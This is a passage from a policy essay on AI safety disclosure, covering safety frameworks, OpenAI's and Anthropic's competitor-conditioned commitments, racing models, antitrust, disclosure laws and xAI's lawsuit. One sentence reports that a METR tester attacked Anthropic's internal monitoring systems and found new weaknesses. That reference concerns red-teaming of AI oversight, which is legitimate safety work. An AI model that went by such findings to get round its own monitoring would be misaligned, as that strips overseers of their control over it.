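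There is some evidence from other industries that disclosure raises standards. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The evidence from restaurants is more doubtful. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same fall in admissions in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

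Showing that grades prevent harm is harder than showing that they improve what graders measure. It will be even harder for AI, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to tell whether developers with better grades cause fewer of them.

Grading AI developers has had mixed results at best. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's bad grade in 2025 evidently did not persuade it to catch up. Anthropic came first in both editions, but between the two it weakened its promise to pause development.

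Good methods can also spread without any pressure when a developer reads about one and adopts it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards contain a few methods worth copying, such as training a model against an automated attacker. However, much of the best-documented learning has involved private access. Charnock and colleagues describe how a member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, using access that readers of Anthropic's website don't have.

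### What twelve frameworks share

METR proposed the idea of a published safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three detailed frameworks that then existed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the time of the updated 2025 edition, there were twelve. The first three contain all nine elements that METR looked for. The table shows how many of the nine later frameworks contain each element.

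| Element | Later frameworks that include it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 9 |
| A process for updating the framework | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full capability | 4 |

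All nine newcomers promised safeguards and some form of oversight, which most large companies would probably have had anyway. Only five set conditions for halting development, and only four committed to testing thorough enough to show when a threshold had been reached. If visibility alone raised standards, the newcomers should have adopted these harder commitments too, since all could read the first three frameworks. The count also gives vague and firm promises equal weight, so it probably overstates how much the frameworks agree.

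The frameworks also resemble each other for reasons besides companies reading their rivals' versions. Sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and METR's own proposal gave them a common starting point. The dangers the frameworks cover most often (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) are also ones that anyone working on catastrophic risk would probably list.

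The leading developers have moved apart on some subjects, even though they can read each other's frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation.

### OpenAI's clause on weaker rivals

OpenAI's framework has a section on what happens if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements for that kind of danger, but it must first meet these conditions:

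- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this;
- it judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's reckless release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a strict filter on another prevents fewer attacks and still inconveniences honest users. This argument is reasonable but can be taken too far, because a second weakly protected model still gives attackers another chance. Some of them may only know how to use OpenAI's product or may be banned from the rival's.

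Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on some scale and a rival's score 40. The last condition would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to 41. A rival with the same clause could not respond by lowering its own, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's. The clause alone therefore cannot start an endless downward spiral. But it could let the least careful developer of a dangerous model determine roughly how careful OpenAI has to be, unless OpenAI concluded that the change would add meaningfully to the risk.

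Publication makes the clause easier to use, since OpenAI needs evidence about a rival's safeguards before it can confirm that they are weaker. A vague framework might not provide enough evidence, but a detailed one could show that the rival's safeguards are stronger than OpenAI had assumed, which would remove the excuse for using the clause.

A less noticed passage in OpenAI's framework has a similar effect with fewer conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk already created by other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI does not have to announce separately when this affects the decision, although it does promise in the framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

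Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The obvious objection is that OpenAI would be judging both its rival's safeguards and its own while it had a commercial reason to find the rival's inadequate. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, but said the older document remained the foundation of its approach. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was rewriting the older document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether the new version keeps the clause will be a fair indication of how OpenAI now thinks about competition.

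Since the attack, OpenAI has been stricter than the clause would suggest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has at times paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards, in a market where delay is expensive. The most likely explanation is the attack and the investigations that followed, which gave OpenAI reasons for caution unrelated to how strict its rivals were.

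### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. It describes a collective action problem, in which everybody would be better off if all were careful but each loses by being careful alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

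An appendix ties three commitments to competitors:

| What Anthropic learns | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
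| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly able to double the pace of AI progress, so the first two promises concern models far beyond ordinary ones.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, two of these promises commit Anthropic to raise its standards when it sees others do well. The third promise is the most practical. If a rival published a good way to stop insiders from stealing model weights, and roughly what it cost, Anthropic would have to seriously try to match it. A disclosure law could help directly here, because a company can only match measures it knows about.

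The second promise is much harder to trigger, because it doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic lacks strong evidence about it. A state law can provide some of this evidence about American developers, but it can't make a Chinese developer publish a framework. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its judgement.

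The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a comparison with competitors if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. It must explain how this affected its decision. If the argument plays a major part, the risk report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. These rules offer better protection than a private decision by executives, though the people judging the case still belong to Anthropic's own governance structure.

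Jared Kaplan put it more bluntly, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author admits that readers could easily have got a different impression.

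The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index complained of a "moving goalpost" at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and concludes that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. All four companies weakened their promises to pause, which supports this conclusion. The rest of the policy texts support it less well, since the leading American frameworks have generally grown longer and cover more dangers than before.

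Anthropic has since softened the tone of the policy without restoring the old promise. Anthropic (2026) says that version 3.1, from April, clarifies that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. By version 3.4, from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the three commitments do not cover.

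Publishing safety practices probably did not cause this retreat. Kaplan complained about how fast competitors were moving, which he could see from the models they released. Anthropic would have known their pace even if no developer had published a framework.

### When developers learn how capable their rivals are

Knowing that a rival is careful and knowing that it is close behind may have opposite effects on a developer's safety standards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of the effect of a close rival. It describes several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world.

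Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more in the race than reducing safety.

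Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. With n teams, and no safety level able to exceed 1, the results are:

- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

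The last result follows from comparing the second team's payoffs. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must accept a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will hold back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A leader can therefore be more careful the further ahead it is, and has to take large risks to stay in front when its lead is small.

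Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. For two teams, their equations give these average chances of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

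In both settings, danger increases most when teams learn their own capability. Real developers test their own systems, so no disclosure rule can return them to the first column. Publication moves them from the second column to the third, which raises the danger in the first setting but lowers it in the second. The model therefore supports secrecy less than its general conclusion suggests.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) explains why disclosure can either raise or lower safety standards. In its model, a small lead improves a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Public information helps when it shows that the race is not close, because the teams can relax, but it does harm when it shows that the race is close, and the harm can outweigh the benefit. Anthropic's first conditional promise is much the same,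 since Anthropic must delay for safety if there is clear evidence that it has a long lead, but not if there is evidence of a close rival.

Both models concern information about capability, so they have little bearing on publishing safety practices. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, is more relevant. It argues that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust others to do the same, and visible safeguards are one way to earn that trust. In the simulations in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, voluntary commitments worked well when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them. Breaches can be punished only if someone detects them, which is an argument for publishing what developers promise and whether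 they keep it.

All of these models simplify heavily. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner and a disaster that harms everyone equally. Actual developers release AI systems every few months, can hire each other's staff, and may face lawsuits long before anyone wins. The theoretical models are more useful for showing which facts might be dangerous to reveal than for estimating how dangerous revealing them would be.

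Developers increasingly use their best models internally to do AI research, and Charnock and colleagues identify the computing power devoted to this work as one such fact. If a developer published that it had moved a large share of its computing power from serving customers to internal research, its rivals might conclude that it was about to pull ahead and feel compelled to do the same. In the terms of the racing model, they would have learned that the gap was closing or that somebody else was opening one. Charnock and colleagues would still have developers disclose the information, but as a rough summary or, where that could worsen the race, only to regulators and to outside reviewers bound to secrecy.

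The argument is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect. SB 53 does not require developers to publish such figures, but they volunteer some of this information when it suits them. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. Competitors must have learned at least as much from that as they would have from a rough figure on computing.

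### Publishing to everyone and talking in private

The simplest way for developers to raise standards together would be to meet and agree on them, but this is risky under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that publishes its framework because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction between agreeing with others and obeying a law in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when it held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent limits had not conspired to fix rents.

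Private exchanges between competitors are different because they may be evidence of an agreement or may themselves restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm and consider who can see the information. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who circulated detailed reports of each firm's sales and prices among themselves. Four years later it allowed flooring makers to share average costs and past sales that did not identify individual customers and were open to the public. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let a case proceed against oil companies that had exchanged salary data, partly because their employees could not see the data.

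Public information may still create antitrust problems if companies use it to signal to each other. In the early 1990s the Justice Department accused airlines of using a shared fare database to propose price rises and withdraw them if rivals did not follow, and the airlines settled. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a maker of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. Anthropic's promise to delay a model if competitors are equally careful slightly resembles such an invitation, because delay reduces what customers can buy. But the promise has an obvious safety purpose and does not mention prices, so a similar case against Anthropic seems unlikely.

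Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between rivals, even on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay its introduction, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Engineers from the three companies had met to discuss exhaust-cleaning systems. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. In both cases, according to the authorities, companies used what they knew of their rivals' plans to hold standards down. Public disclosure would have made this harder to hide, but it might not have stopped the companies from converging on the legal minimum.

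AI developers already share some safety information privately. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a voluntary arrangement for exchanging it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of the arrangement are public. It argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter deeper cooperation, such as testing one another's models or reporting near-misses, even if the companies would win. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024, and the American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors the same year.

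Some exchanges probably carry less antitrust risk than the companies fear. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies did it properly. A warning about a new way around a safety filter is similar, unlike a discussion of when each company will release its next model.

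An agreement to slow down development would carry the greatest antitrust risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat it as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

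Opponents suspect a commercial motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would protect established companies from newcomers. The carmakers' history partly supports this suspicion. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by setting the minimum standard itself, since developers would not need to agree on one. SB 53 sets no such standard, so each developer still decides alone whether to promise more than its rivals.

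## Who bears the cost of disclosure, and do trade secrets escape?

Disclosure costs developers money in two ways. They have to pay people to gather the facts, write the documents and check them with lawyers, and they may lose business to rivals who read them. Preparation costs are hardest on small companies, but SB 53 spares them nearly all of these costs. The loss to rivals, called the proprietary cost, is central to xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, California's law on training data. xAI says the law would force it to give away trade secrets, but what developers have published under it so far is too general to reveal many.

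### Preparing the documents

Suppose it costs a developer of any size $2 million a year to write a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and have lawyers review everything. That is 4% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 million, but 0.04% for one with $5 billion.

The revenue threshold in SB 53 removes most of this difference. Earlier versions of the bill had a threshold only for computing power. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Under the revenue threshold, a developer with sales of $50 million publishes only the seven service details. If this costs $20,000, which seems high for a list of facts its staff already know, the developer also spends 0.04% of its revenue.

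For a developer just over the $500 million threshold, the heavier duties would cost 0.4% of revenue, which is unlikely to deter it from growing. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a large company would also face the heavier duties.

Even frontier developers below the threshold are not small by ordinary standards. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140 million. Newer chips may lower this figure, but a company that can spend anything close to it can also afford to write a report. The typical start-up, which buys access to someone else's model, has no duties under SB 53.

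AB 2013 does much less to protect small companies, because it has no size threshold. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), it has no general exemption for open-weight models either. It also covers companies that substantially modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular job). A legal guide on Mondaq advises companies to inventory every system they have released or modified since January 2022, document where the data came from, and involve lawyers throughout development. A three-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may have no records of the original training data, and it isn't yet clear how much the company must report about data it never collected.

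Some supporters of small developers have opposed transparency bills for this reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fought another California bill, AB 412, which would have required developers to track copyrighted works in their training data. The group called the bill a threat to small developers, and Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed the Legislature's decision to postpone it.

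### Who has estimated the cost?

No public agency appears to have estimated what SB 53 costs developers. The closest official figure comes from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed in September 2024 that developers of the largest models report regularly to the government on their training, security and safety tests. It estimated that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total and that at most 15 companies would have to do it. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each a year, or $67,000 at $200 an hour. The rule never took effect, and it covered only confidential reports, which need less legal review than material published on a website.

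When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, added that a company without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. These figures cover much more than disclosure and are a poor guide to costs for frontier models, but they show that fixed costs can far exceed the cost of documenting one product.

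Official forecasts can also be much too low. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission predicted that new reports on internal controls would cost each listed company about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fees. In its 2009 survey, companies that also needed an auditor's opinion reported average costs of about $2.3 million. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and these may well cost more than all the written disclosures that California requires.

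Large developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards before SB 53, so only part of the cost of producing them comes from the law. But they must publish a new transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, so the cost rises with the number of releases.

### Public accounts and innovation in Europe

The best evidence on how publication affects small innovative companies concerns financial accounts. European rules require limited companies to publish their accounts, and companies above certain size thresholds must publish more. Each country sets these thresholds within European limits, so similar companies in different countries can have different duties.

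Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke used these differences in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019) to compare innovation in industries where a country's thresholds caught many companies with innovation in industries where they caught few. They also studied a German reform that took effect in 2007, when the government began to seriously enforce the duty to publish accounts. Many companies had ignored that duty and now had to disclose information they had kept private.

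Both comparisons suggested that compulsory publication of accounts discourages innovation. Breuer and colleagues attribute this to proprietary costs: a company has less reason to develop something new if its accounts will reveal the profits to rivals. Competitors, suppliers and customers did learn from the accounts, but this did not make up for the fall in the number of companies innovating. Innovation became concentrated in a few large firms in each industry.

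It makes sense that publishing accounts hurts small companies more. The accounts of a company with one product show roughly how profitable that product is, whereas a large company's accounts combine many products. A large company can also enter a profitable market more easily after reading about it. But companies whose inventions the American patent law of 1999 made public sooner increased their research spending, probably in part because a patent owner keeps exclusive rights to the invention after publication. Companies that publish their accounts and developers that name their data sources get no such protection.

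The European result therefore applies better to AB 2013 than to SB 53. AB 2013 requires small developers as well as large ones to describe their data, while SB 53 lets small developers read the large developers' frameworks without publishing their own. A start-up that trains a legal assistant on an unusual archive could lose its main advantage if it named the archive, because a larger rival could buy access to the same material. Still, the accounts in the European study contained figures, and the AB 2013 summaries published so far contain much less that a rival could use.

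### xAI's claims against AB 2013

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of a model's training data that covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected and first used it. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continues.

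xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues mainly that rivals would gain far more than customers from a public summary of its training data. It uses legal data as an example. Every developer can use court websites, but one that also finds less obvious sources, or assembles a collection of legal briefs, may train a better model. If that developer had to name its sources, rivals could acquire them. Disclosing the size of the data would help rivals see what they lacked, and disclosing the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thought most useful. xAI argues that customers care about how well a model performs, and that it already publishes test results on this.

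xAI turns this into three constitutional claims. It says that California is taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. California answers that the law requires only general, factual information about a product, that this information helps people compare models and judge where a model's biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

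Federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. The table follows PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

| Issue | xAI's position | Ruling on 4 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | California may penalise it for publishing too little | Accepted, since the state would not rule this out |
| Taking of property | Publication destroys its trade secrets | Unlikely to succeed as argued |
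| Compelled speech | The law must pass the strictest test, and fails any test | A "distinct possibility" of success, but not a likelihood |
| Vagueness | The law leaves "dataset" and the level of detail undefined | Unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far |

Bernal ruled only on whether xAI would probably win, not on whether the law is constitutional, and he expected the parties to produce more evidence on several questions. He was less sympathetic to xAI's vagueness argument, noting that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

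xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Bernal then paused the case in his own court. Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November and seemed doubtful about xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They mentioned recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that one of them, Judge Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

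### Has any trade secret escaped?

Trade secrets can count as property under the American Constitution. The Supreme Court held this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to the federal government. A secret qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. Whether forced disclosure is a taking depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably have expected the secret to stay confidential under the law at the time.

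xAI has a fairly good argument on expectations. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it, so developers chose some of their data without knowing that they would have to describe it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could strengthen the claim. xAI also says that it binds its staff to confidentiality and limits who can see each dataset.

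xAI has not shown that it owns a particular secret. Judge Bernal accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. xAI had conceded that many companies use overlapping data, and it had not claimed that its own data was unique or that its cleaning methods were unusual. It can fill these gaps if the case continues. Courts have issued orders protecting training data in copyright suits against AI developers, so xAI could probably show its evidence to the judge without revealing it to rivals.

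The bigger difficulty for xAI is that other developers have complied while revealing little that a competitor would not have guessed. According to a legal survey on Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries that address the twelve topics, but neither named a specific dataset. They listed broad groups such as public information, private data from partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI acknowledged that its data "may be protected by copyright". Anthropic gave a little more detail, including that it uses a general-purpose web crawler to collect public material.

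xAI published a similar summary the day after it sued, in a document titled as its frontier AI framework. It says this summary reveals no trade secrets, but fears that California will find it inadequate and demand more. The law does not define "high-level", and in January, when Sokhansanj was writing, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor brought an enforcement action. If Bonta accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes anything from it. But customers would also learn very little, and an artist who wanted to know whether a model had trained on her drawings would rarely find out.

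Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call the summary California requires "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and point out that makers of food, drugs and cars also resisted disclosure. Both are lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California. The comparison is fair for the summaries published so far, but an ingredient list can be a valuable secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because it took the companies' trade secrets. California's law is therefore less vulnerable to the same challenge if it requires less detail.

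Developers may have another reason to be vague. The law makes them state whether their data includes protected works, and the Mondaq guide warns that the answer could encourage copyright owners to sue. A trade-secret exemption would not remove this risk.

### Would the same reasoning reach safety disclosures?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts can apply one of three tests to a disclosure law, and the choice of test determines how hard the law is to justify.

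| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that control speech because of its content | A compelling purpose and a law closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial purpose, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Lenient review, from *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, without an undue burden |

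Bernal chose the middle test. Courts in the Ninth Circuit normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that makes a company speak directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial. He found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech because the disclosures describe a product to potential customers. A buyer might want to know, for instance, whether a model had trained on particular medical data. Extracts in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he was tempted by the lenient test but hesitated because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertisements. On appeal, California is asking for the lenient test and xAI for the strict one.

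The takings argument is much weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and Sokhansanj calls provisions like this a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims.

Ben Rashkovich's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in Transformer, warns that a broad ruling for xAI on the speech argument could threaten SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in those two states, though their judges might follow its reasoning. Rashkovich thinks California is more likely to win.

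A narrower ruling for California might not protect every part of SB 53. The service details fit Bernal's reasoning easily, since they tell customers what a product does and the terms of use. A safety framework fits less well, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers, and a company's account of how it judges that risk includes opinions and predictions as well as facts. A developer could argue that the framework is not commercial speech at all.

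In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument, finding that some reporting duties in AB 587, another California law, probably violated the First Amendment (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). That law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Those subjects are more politically divisive than the security of model weights, but in a framework, too, a company describes its policies in its own words.

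On the other hand, California has a stronger reason to require safety disclosures. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling a purpose as a government can have, so a court would probably focus on whether publication helps prevent them and whether a confidential report would do as well. Thin frameworks would weaken the state's case on the first point, because it is hard to argue that a nearly empty document makes anyone safer.

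### Does secrecy protect established companies?

xAI's argument assumes that secrecy helps companies innovate, but it can also protect those already in the market. Established developers have experienced safety teams and can hire people who know how their rivals work. A newcomer has less of this knowledge and gains more from reading a published framework than Google does. xAI itself is a fairly late entrant, having begun to develop models in 2023, and it might have liked to read its older rivals' data sources then. Now it wants to protect its own.

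Rules for developers can also favour the companies that are allowed to read them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for the federal government to review advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described uninvited companies as still "in the dark about its contents".

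On 9 September, a left-right coalition of 28 organisations told Trump that the framework "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The clearest argument about competition is in Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (The Next Web, 2026), which reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows what reviewers want to see, and when, can plan a release around them, while one that doesn't may waste time or stay out of the process. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some people in the industry thought companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

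A White House official answered part of the complaint by saying it was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The president's order classifies the process for testing models' hacking abilities and does not require publication of the framework. There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since an attacker could learn from them, but it does not explain why a small developer can't read how to apply, what access the government wants, or how long a review takes.

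Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued four federal agencies for the unclassified parts of the AI framework, including the terms of participation and the participants' names. A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy, saying that unclassified information need not be "broadcast" to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the framework was still unpublished on 6 October, when Democrats pressed the White House about it.

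Nobody has shown that a company lost customers or delayed a model because it could not read the framework. The review is voluntary, and few small companies have models powerful enough to need one. The complaint is still reasonable, because the government could publish its own entry rules without revealing any developer's trade secrets. Publishing a company's training data is harder to justify, since the company would bear the loss and its largest rivals might gain the most.

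## Can attackers use published safety information?

Published safety information helps an attacker only if it contains something the attacker could not easily learn by using the model. Even then, publication can reduce the danger overall if it leads someone to quickly fix the weakness it reveals. A transparency report that meets only SB 53's minimum requirements probably helps attackers very little, but a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help them a lot.

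### Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

Programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system becomes safer when outsiders can inspect it and report its flaws. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" expresses the opposite view. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. In his model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, shown here with an example of each.

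| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone already has | Open source: program code that many outsiders can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a map of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning about a flaw that many companies still have |

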